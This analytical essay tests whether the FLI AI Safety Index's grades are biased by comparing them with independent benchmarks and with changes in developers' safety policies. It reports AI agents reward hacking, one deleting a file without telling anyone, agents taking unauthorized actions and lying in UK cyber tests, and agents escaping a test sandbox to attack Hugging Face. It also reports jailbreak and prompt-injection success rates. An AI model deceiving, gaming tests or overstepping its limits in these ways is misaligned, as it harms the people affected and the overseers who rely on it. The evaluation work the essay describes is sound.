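The sheets also contain plain mistakes. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of five tests, Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on the test for social bias, perhaps because it answered in the wrong format. Its printed average of 0.87 leaves out that zero, while Mistral's average of 0.67 includes its 0.14 on the same test and would be 0.81 without it. On Stanford's other benchmark, AIR-Bench, Gemini's overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores, so it can't be their average. FLI also printed survey answers about incident response in Alibaba Cloud's row, although Alibaba submitted no survey and the answers may well be Z.ai's.

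These mistakes don't all skew scores in the same direction, and none involves Anthropic. They look like carelessness. Each affects an indicator worth about 2% of the total, so they matter mainly for developers with close scores near the bottom of the ranking.

### Do open weights cost points?

Mistral's complaint that FLI penalizes openness accurately describes one indicator, protection from fine-tuning, which covers whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models without any such protection, so they can hardly score well on it. Risk Treatment, one of the four safety-framework indicators, also covers controlling access to models, which a company gives up when it lets anyone download them.

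Other parts of the index favor open developers, who get some credit for giving researchers deep access, as described above. Under user privacy, FLI considers whether customers can keep their data from the developer by running its best model on their own machines, which Anthropic's customers can't do.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mistral got an F instead of an A on both fine-tuning and Risk Treatment because it releases its weights. Restoring both A grades would add 0.24 to its overall score, raising it from 0.33 to 0.57, which is still below xAI's 0.65 and far below Meta's 1.32. Mistral would pass DeepSeek, but only if DeepSeek, which also releases its weights, got no points back.

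Mistral also had the worst overall result on all four benchmarks, which test the model before customers alter it. Z.ai's model is just as open and had the best score on AIR-Bench, 0.94, compared with 0.40 for Mistral's. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break company policies or government rules. Developers disagree about what a safe model should do, and one that wants customers to set their own limits might not care about a low score.

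Alibaba Cloud complicates the pattern of closed companies at the top and open ones at the bottom. It keeps the weights of its strongest model private and releases only those of weaker ones, yet it ranks just below Z.ai.

### Chinese developers and the briefing on Chinese law

Chinese developers could object that a checklist of voluntary promises makes them look negligent because they mostly follow government rules instead. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this with a briefing on Chinese regulation, carried over from the previous edition.

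The briefing separates binding national laws from local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy speeches, and explains how much force each has. Companies that break national rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can lose their licenses. Voluntary standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. FLI then summarizes the rules that apply in each domain.

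In places FLI does more than explain the context. For watermarks, which help people recognize AI-generated content, it recorded a "Yes" for all three Chinese developers because a 2025 national standard requires labels. For the other companies it looked for an actual product feature, and it found no watermark at Anthropic or Mistral. Assuming that companies obey the law is generous, because FLI reports in the same sheets that a Chinese government agency had named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorized, even though Chinese law forbids unnecessary collection.

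Chinese developers also got some leniency on safety frameworks. FLI's scale gives an F to a company with no credible framework. None of Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral has published one. Mistral got an F, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. That put them only a third of a letter grade below xAI, which has a framework.

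The briefing can't help Chinese developers where their government has made no relevant rules. FLI found no binding national rules on testing for extreme risks and no Chinese system for protecting AI whistleblowers. Chinese developers did badly in both areas, with three F's for Risk Assessment, and two F's and a D- for governance. A company that waits for state instructions before acting will have little to show in these domains until the government issues rules.

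Reviewers then faulted the companies for waiting, and described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". This criticism gives Chinese developers their best argument that the criteria are skewed. FLI itself wants governments to bind AI companies by law and doubts that voluntary promises will hold, yet American companies get more credit in its index for their promises than Chinese companies get for deferring to a regulator. The reviewers would presumably answer that the company building a dangerous system understands it best and shouldn't wait to be told what to do.

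Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms and Alibaba Cloud a C-, even though Alibaba Cloud did better on both Stanford benchmarks and on TrustLLM, a test of qualities such as truthfulness and fairness. The two were about level on the Center for AI Safety's tests. The other five indicators may justify the grades, since reviewers praised Google DeepMind's watermarks and Alibaba doesn't let users opt out of having their content used for training. But Google faces lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, which seem at least as serious as anything listed for Alibaba. The grades could be challenged on this basis, although the true gap may be very small and the company that benefits is Google DeepMind, not Anthropic.

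FLI has not shown how much difference the briefing makes. It could ask reviewers to grade the Chinese developers before and after reading it, then publish both averages. If the grades barely changed, Chinese developers would have good reason to say the correction is mostly for show.

### The case for keeping these indicators

A rater can include a hazard that some companies doubt exists. A fire inspector checks for sprinklers even if the factory owner thinks fires are unlikely, and owners who worry about fire will naturally get better marks. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a safety rating should cover how companies prepare for one, although leaving this out might make the rating look more neutral.

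Low-scoring companies also recognize loss of control as a risk. xAI's framework names it as one of its two main risks, and Meta added it to its framework in 2026. The rules that FLI cites in its defense cover some of the same dangers. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. State laws in California, New York and Illinois cover risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

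Support for outside research is easy to defend as a criterion on the same grounds. Independent researchers can find flaws that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose, and they need access and money to do it. FLI could make this indicator fairer by giving equal credit for work on fraud, abuse or medical errors, whether or not the researchers are connected to the safety community. Lobbying belongs in the index too, because a company can promise restraint in its framework while working to defeat laws that would enforce it. FLI would do better to state which laws it thinks a responsible company should support, so that readers who disagree can discount the lobbying grade.

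Survey participation is harder to justify as a separate indicator, since the answers already improve the evidence about a company. FLI could report who replied instead. Signing the Superintelligence Statement is the weakest indicator, because it requires nothing of a company and doesn't change how the company tests or guards its models. Z.ai's chief executive could sign while the company kept releasing its best models without protection against tampering. FLI could list the signatories beside the grades instead of counting their signatures toward the grades. The ranking would hardly change, and critics would lose their clearest example of a company earning credit for agreeing with the rater.

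## What outside raters and direct tests of models find

Anthropic is at or near the top of most comparisons that test models directly or come from raters with fewer ties to the safety community, and xAI is usually near the bottom. Anthropic should do worse in these comparisons if it leads the scorecards because of who grades it or how much it writes about itself. But it often comes second, behind OpenAI on some tests and Google on others, and in one British government exercise it apparently did far worse than OpenAI.

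### Stanford's transparency index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored AI developers on how much they disclose about their data, their models and how people use those models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The project's advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a book on AI "snake oil". Both seem unlikely to favor a company because it worries about superintelligence.

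IBM came first in Stanford's ranking with 95 points, against an average of 41. Writer and AI21, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, also beat Anthropic. FLI grades none of the three. Among the eight companies that both FLI and Stanford cover, Anthropic comes first, as it does at FLI. Google beat OpenAI, as it does at AI Lab Watch but not at FLI or SaferAI. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

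Differences in the evidence available on each company can't easily explain Anthropic's lead here, because they put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each developer for a report on its own disclosures. Google, OpenAI and Meta sent one, but Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers collected their information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Anthropic still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, and it might have come closer to IBM if it had sent a report.

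Anthropic's lead on openness is also fairly new. Of the six companies that Stanford CRFM scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI took the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose to second. Anthropic rose mainly because its score fell less than the others. It lost fewer than 10 points between 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29. The researchers made several indicators stricter between those two editions, so the drops don't necessarily mean the companies became more secretive.

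Stanford's index also helps test Mistral's complaint that FLI penalizes openness. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed models, overall and in every domain. But a company can let anyone download a model and still explain very little about how it made it. Mistral's score fell 37 points, the largest drop of any company, and Mistral, like Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for basic facts about its model, such as its size and design.

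### Gray Swan's tests

A developer gets no credit for a well-written policy when someone tests the model itself. Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI security testing, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) exploits a loophole to get a good score without properly doing the job. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

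| Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Google | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and other open-weight developers | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results between them. Ranking the five developers in these results that FLI also grades by their best result gives nearly the same order as FLI's Summer 2026 edition. Only OpenAI and Anthropic swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.9.

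That figure depends on which models we choose. If we use Gemini 3.8 Flash for Google instead of its best Gemini 4 model, Google drops from third to last and the correlation falls to 0.6. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 also did worse than Google's best model. One developer's models can differ from each other as much as they differ from a rival's, so a single test result is an unreliable basis for grading a company.

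The exact figures are uncertain too. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to OpenAI's or to that of Google's best model. An error of that size would not bring it near Grok's rate.

Google does better on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. Gray Swan measured the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. InternetUA reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, with another Gemini model at 2.5% and the Claude models close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

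OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra resisted requests for help with chemical and biological weapons better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without being told which ones they are attacking, so they can't go easier on a company they like. In the November 2026 contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest, with 11.4%. Of these comparisons, the contests come closest to blind re-scoring, but they don't test how FLI's reviewers read a policy.

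Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later chaired its safety and security committee. This ties Gray Swan directly to the developer with the best cheating score. Apart from the unnamed adviser, no tie on record between SaferAI and Anthropic is as close. Anyone who distrusts FLI because an Anthropic investor sits on its board has as much reason to distrust Gray Swan's results for OpenAI.

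Gray Swan also does business with developers. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them test results they can cite when they release a model. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, which is more than FLI publishes about its reviewers. Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, but Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection and in the November contest.

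### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model.

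FAR.AI shares funders with the safety community, so its leaderboard is a weaker outside check than Stanford's index. But shared funding doesn't explain this result well, because OpenAI did as well as Anthropic. Gray Swan, whose strongest known tie is to OpenAI, also placed xAI well behind both companies.

FAR.AI launched the leaderboard with a minimum standard that it assembled from defenses some developers already use. This makes the standard realistic, but the companies whose defenses FAR.AI copied are likely to do well, while a developer that protects its models in some other way might get less credit than it deserves.

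The gap is also much larger than any in FLI's grades. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a roughly hundredfold difference between the strongest and weakest safeguards. In FLI's Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.27 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Both results can be right, because FLI averages many practices and Google does well on many of them. The hundredfold gap matters more to someone worried mainly about terrorists using a chatbot.

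### Tests by governments

Government testers don't depend on donations from investors in AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute has counted how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, by breaking the rules or going outside the task to reach the goal. All the models it checked did so at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives these rates, from 475 runs of each model:

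| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |

The Claude models together cheated in about 8.5% of runs, and the GPT models in about 12.7%. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are neighbors in the table, cheated in about 43 and 54 runs respectively, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

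Gray Swan ranked the two companies in the opposite order. The institute tested older models on cybersecurity puzzles, while Gray Swan used ordinary work tasks, so OpenAI's models may have improved or may do better on Gray Swan's kind of task. The institute isn't entirely outside the safety community either, since David Krueger, one of FLI's reviewers, was a founding research director there.

A second exercise by the same institute, reported in August 2026, went badly for Anthropic. The institute ran agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 122 times. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs (Jungco, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, attributes 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's model and two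 to OpenAI's.

A blog is a weak source for such an important number, but Semafor also singled out Claude. It reported that Claude tried to get malicious code into a real software project, used false identities to deceive a developer, and then lied about what it had done. Semafor pointed out that this seems to violate Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should basically never lie or deceive. FLI gives companies credit for publishing rules of this kind.

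The count of 17 to 2 probably exaggerates the difference between the companies. All 19 actions took place in 10 runs, so a single run could account for several of them, and a fair comparison would also need the number of runs per model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. The researchers weren't sure when the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real. Anthropic told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation.

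The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, has also looked for cheating, though on much older models. It checked whether agents had solved any of 40 cybersecurity tasks by finding the answers online. It found four cases, too few to rank the developers: three for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the models from Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

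The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four refused at first and then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. On that evidence, Anthropic's safeguards failed just as xAI's did, so the test doesn't rank the two developers. FAR.AI found a very large difference between their safeguards because it measured how hard they were to break, not just whether anyone could break them.

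### Chinese and open-weight models

Most of the tests above cover few Chinese models. Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at Berkeley, published an agent-safety ranking of 15 open-weight models in December 2026. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for help with fraud, hacking and invading people's privacy. Each model received each request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped.

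On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did best, helping in 3.6%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was next at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash was the worst at 44.2%. Moonshot and MiniMax are both Chinese, so grouping Chinese developers together at the bottom of a table would hide the fivefold difference between these two companies' models. FLI grades neither Moonshot nor MiniMax.

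A scorecard that included only one test could also make Moonshot look careful or reckless, depending on the test. Its model Kimi was among the best open-weight models at refusing dangerous requests from the user, but one of the worst on Gray Swan's test of resistance to instructions hidden in other material.

The definition of a failure changes the results. If a model fails when it complies at least once in five tries, the average failure rate rises from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rises from 44.2% to 68.3%. 凤凰网科技 also reports that in 29.5% of cases a model started to act before refusing. A test that scored only the final answer would have counted those cases as successful refusals.

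Comparing open models with closed ones is even harder. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a safety index covering 56 models on December 1, 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five tests and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

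Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any safeguards those services include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without the separate filters that can block dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would leave the filters out. That is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker could get from each model. But Mistral's objection to FLI, that customers add their own safeguards, applies here too.

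### Where the results agree

The next table shows how Anthropic did in the comparisons that included at least one other leading developer, leaving out NIST's very small count.

| What the comparison measured | Anthropic's result | Who did better | Who did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, 13 companies | First among those FLI grades | IBM, Writer, AI21 | xAI and Midjourney |
| Cheating on work tasks, 20 models | Second among developers, by best model | OpenAI | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, then xAI |
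| Resistance to hidden instructions | Close behind the leader | Google | Nvidia |
| Cost of breaking safeguards, 4 models | Safeguards held, as did OpenAI's | Nobody | xAI and Google |
| Cheating in British cyber tests, 5 models | Better of two developers | Nobody | OpenAI |
| Unauthorized actions in British cyber tests, 2 models | Apparently worse of two developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Covert tests by a US agency, 4 chatbots | Gave way | Nobody | All four gave way |

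xAI's low position is the most consistent result. Stanford's researchers, Gray Swan and FAR.AI have different funders and measured different things, and xAI did badly with all of them. It would take quite a coincidence for each to have its own unfair reason for marking xAI down. FLI's low grade for xAI therefore probably reflects something real about the company, although these results can't show whether an F is the right grade.

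There is less support for Anthropic's clear lead over OpenAI in FLI's domain grades. OpenAI did better in some direct tests and Anthropic in others. Results were also mixed in 2025, when the two companies tested each other's models. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, OpenAI's o3 seemed "better aligned than Claude 4 Opus", but several other OpenAI models raised more concerns than either Claude model.

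Even if Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behave about equally well, FLI's 0.38 gap between the companies could be fair, because measured behavior makes up only about 7% of FLI's score and Anthropic may have better policies and governance. But favoritism or skewed criteria would be hardest to detect in the scoring of policies and governance. The direct tests are good evidence that Anthropic belongs near the top, but they provide little support for putting it clearly ahead of OpenAI.

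Google's position varies the most. Its newest models did best on prompt injection, but one of its older models did worst on reward hacking, and FAR.AI needed few resources to make another fail its test. FLI ranks the company third, which is a fair average of these results but doesn't show how widely they vary.

The scorecard results for Meta and Mistral are the hardest to check. FAR.AI, the British institute and the Government Accountability Office tested neither company's models, and Arena's ranking covers only open-weight models. Both companies rank in the lower half of Stanford's index, but that index measures openness. Mistral's last place at FLI therefore has less outside support than xAI's low ranking there.

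### What these comparisons leave out

A transparency index can reward a company for admitting to bad practice. A company that publishes a full and honest account of how little it tests its models would score higher than one that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing, even though the second company would be safer. IBM's score of 95 shows that it explains its models well, but it doesn't show that IBM could control a system as capable as those from OpenAI or Anthropic.

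Tests of models have the opposite weakness, because they reveal little about the company. We can't infer from a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon whether its developer protects whistleblowers, guards its model against theft or would delay a profitable release. Good test scores don't rule out serious incidents either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. By December, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Its newer models may well be better, but a few dozen scenarios can't show how a thousand agents will behave together.

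These outside raters may also share some of FLI's assumptions. Gray Swan's list of catastrophic risks covers chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are almost the same dangers that worry the safety community. FAR.AI tests only for help with severe attacks. If FLI's criteria give too much weight to rare disasters, these two comparisons won't reveal it.

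The list of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index is a better check on that point, because companies that sell or use AI helped write it. Artificial Analysis developed it with Nvidia and Microsoft, and about two dozen other organizations supported the work, none of them graded by FLI. The list covers five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, how AI treats its users, and bias. Harmful content includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so concern about extreme misuse is not limited to the safety community. But loss of control has no area of its own, while FLI bases a sixth of its score on existential safety.

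The companies behind this list have a stake in the results too. Nvidia, Microsoft and AI21 all develop models, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, because people disagree about the right answers or because the answers depend heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it means the index can't settle disagreements about which harms a safety scorecard should count.

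## How scores moved when companies changed their conduct

The known ties between raters and developers hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the developers' policies changed a lot. If grades are based on evidence, they should change when a company changes its conduct. SaferAI's scores for Anthropic did, and so did Meta's scores from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). But FLI's grades for Anthropic's policies rose after Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, which is awkward for the raters. xAI's fall in FLI's ranking is not evidence either way, because other low-ranked companies fell with it.

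Comparisons over time can miss some favoritism. If a rater gives a close developer the same bonus every year, the bonus cancels out when we subtract one year's score from the next. For example, if a rater always adds 0.3 to Alder's score and Alder's practices get worse by 0.5, the score falls by 0.5, just as it would with an unbiased rater. These comparisons can only reveal a rater who reacts too little to bad news about a close developer or to good news about a distant one.

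### SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic

SaferAI gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5 in its first ratings, in October 2024. On October 15, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and SaferAI lowered the score to 1.9. Anthropic called the new version "more flexible and nuanced" in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and said it still would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. SaferAI gives less credit for flexible wording than for firm promises, so a lower score was predictable.

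The revision also weakened the policy in a way outsiders can check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research center GovAI, Williams and Freund trace a clause that lets Anthropic relax its safeguards. In the first version, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. That situation is much more ordinary, so SaferAI moved the score in the right direction.

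In July 2025, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score again, from 1.9 out of 5 (equivalent to 38%) to 35%. TIME reported that this was partly because Anthropic had changed its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models. The change removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that caliber. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process".

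The July score is harder to interpret because SaferAI had also changed its method. It told TIME that the more detailed method explained some of the differences, and it now rated only the frameworks instead of everything a company had published. Google DeepMind fell further than Anthropic, from about 28% (twice Meta's score, according to Semafor) to 20%. Campos said that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies, which matters more when SaferAI rates only the policies.

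Anthropic lost only three points for removing a whole commitment, but no single change can lower a score much on a list of 65 criteria worth about 1.5 points each on average. Even a drop from 100% to 0% on two average criteria would have lowered Anthropic's score by only about three points.

There may have been a third downgrade. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% in December 2025, one point below the July figure. Meta also lost a point between the two sets of scores and xAI lost two, so the drop probably has little to do with Anthropic.

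The October 2024 downgrade is the cleanest comparison because it involves one company, one document and one five-point scale. It counts against the idea that SaferAI protects Anthropic. Tallinn's recommended grants to SaferAI in 2024 and 2025 did not prevent either downgrade. The downgrades can't show whether the original score of 2.2 was too generous.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's old policy required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. The company said it would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to FLI, Anthropic now promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

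Anthropic also weakened other promises. It had committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its most dangerous models, but in the new version it only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a case that the risks were acceptable, but Williams and Freund found that it no longer promises this.

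Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful competitors. It also says the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could trigger very expensive safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking it had bound itself to pause alone.

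The Future of Life Institute's reviewers did not accept the argument. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute told the company to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in the Winter 2025 edition to B- in Summer 2026. Its grade for Existential Safety, the domain under which the grading sheet describes the abandoned pledge, rose from D to D+. Its overall score fell from 2.67 to 2.66, mainly because of lower grades for Risk Assessment and Information Sharing.

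A developer close to the safety community broke its best-known promise, and its grades rose in both of the domains that covered the promise. Of everything in the published grades, this looks the most like favoritism.

The obvious innocent explanation is that reviewers grade the whole framework, and Anthropic added a lot to it. Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite". The company now promises:

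- a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally
- a public list of safety goals, which are not binding
- a yearly check by an outside party on whether it followed its own procedures
- outside review of a risk report, but only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from it
- approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors

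In December 2025, after FLI had stopped collecting evidence for the previous edition, Anthropic published a second framework to meet its legal obligations. It covers cyberattacks and manipulation, and defines catastrophe in numbers, as California's law does. FLI's reviewers saw both documents and praised the definitions, thresholds and outside reviews, so we know roughly what they were rewarding.

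Whether these additions justify a higher grade depends on how much the pledge counted toward the old one. Suppose losing the pledge lowered Anthropic's score on Risk Treatment, one of the four indicators in the domain, by two grade points, and reviewers weighed the four equally. The domain grade would fall by 0.5 points. To raise it from a C+ to a B- instead, the other three indicators would each have to gain 1.2 points, more than a full letter grade. That is plausible for governance, where Anthropic added the most, but doubtful for identifying and analyzing risks.

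The real rise may be much smaller, though, because FLI rounds averages to letter grades. An average rising from 2.69 to 2.70 would also appear as a move from C+ to B-. In that case, the other three indicators would need to gain only about two-thirds of a point each.

Williams and Freund also reacted badly to version 3.0 at first and became more positive after studying it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, noted that the escape clause made the old pledge conditional, and found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be evaluating itself. Their view shows that informed people can think the new policy is better on balance, but it is not fully independent, given GovAI's ties to Tallinn and to FLI's reviewer Robert Trager.

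### Did the panel change?

Trager joined FLI's panel for the Summer 2026 edition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley, who had graded the previous edition, were no longer on it. The other six reviewers stayed.

Replacing one reviewer on a small panel can change the average considerably, even if no returning reviewer changes their mind. If one of three graders is replaced by someone who gives Anthropic a full letter more, the average rises most of the way from a C+ to a B-. But a reviewer who was generous to everyone would have raised the other companies' grades too, and Google DeepMind's grade for its framework fell. FLI could test whether the change in reviewers affected the grades, without identifying anyone, by publishing averages for only the six reviewers who graded both editions.

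### How other companies fared

FLI's reviewers accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of retreating from pause pledges as well. The next table shows how each company changed its framework between the last two editions. It also includes xAI because xAI's framework did not change.

| Developer | Framework | Commitment to stop | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rewritten, and a second one added | Dropped | C+ to B- | D to D+ |
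| Meta | Replaced by a longer one | Dropped | D+ to C- | F, unchanged |
| OpenAI | Same since April 2025 | Already conditional | C+, unchanged | D to D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Updated | Already gone | C+ to C | D, unchanged |
| xAI | Same since August 2025 | Unchanged | D+ to D | F, unchanged |

Meta, which has no known tie to FLI, is the most useful comparison. Under its earlier framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level and would not release one at the level below. In April 2026 the company changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It also added loss of control as a risk, promised a report with each major release, and named the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough. Reviewers criticized the weaker commitments but raised Meta's grade by one step, as they had with Anthropic. Closeness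 to FLI is therefore not needed to explain why a company can drop a pledge and still get a better grade.

OpenAI's grade for its framework didn't change, which makes sense because the document hadn't changed. Since April 2025, the policy has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reviewers criticized this retreat in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI made it.

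Google DeepMind's case supports the critics more. In its first framework, the company said it would pause development or deployment if necessary. In the second it said it might, and version 3.0 did not mention pausing. The pledge was therefore already gone before version 3.1, from April 2026, which covered internal use and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) more fully. Google's grade still fell, while Anthropic's rose.

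The reviewers gave reasons for grading Google and Anthropic differently. They said Google's framework doesn't make clear who has the authority to stop a release and provides for no audit, while Anthropic's names the people responsible and promises an outside check each year. Those differences are real, but one can't tell from the published grades whether they justify a gap of two full steps between companies that had the same grade seven months earlier.

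This case is therefore weak evidence of favoritism in grading and better evidence of skewed criteria. Under FLI's method, a company earns credit for describing its risk management in detail, and that credit can outweigh dropping a promise that might have cost it billions. Any developer with enough policy staff can benefit, as Meta did, but Anthropic benefits most because it writes the most detailed policies. A rater who thinks binding limits matter most could grade them as a separate indicator, so that extra reports could not make up for a lost commitment.

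SaferAI's ratings, updated in July 2026, can be used to check whether scores moved when companies changed their conduct. SaferAI scores each criterion separately, so readers can see when a dropped promise lowers a score, even if the average barely changes.

### Meta's rise

Meta got an F in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in December 2024. Yoshua Bengio, who was on that edition's panel, told TIME that such an index could encourage companies to adopt their competitors' better practices. Meta published its first safety framework in 2025, and that July SaferAI raised Meta's score from 14% to 22%. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), published the same day, gave Meta a D.

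SaferAI had worked on both ratings, so they were not independent, and each rater had changed its method since 2024. Still, both raters gave a company with no known ties to them more credit after it published the kind of document they had been asking for.

Meta rose from sixth place in Winter 2025 to fourth in Summer 2026, and its score rose by 0.22, from 1.10 to 1.32. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because the scores of the companies just above it fell so far. The change in score is therefore a better measure of what Meta achieved than the change in rank.

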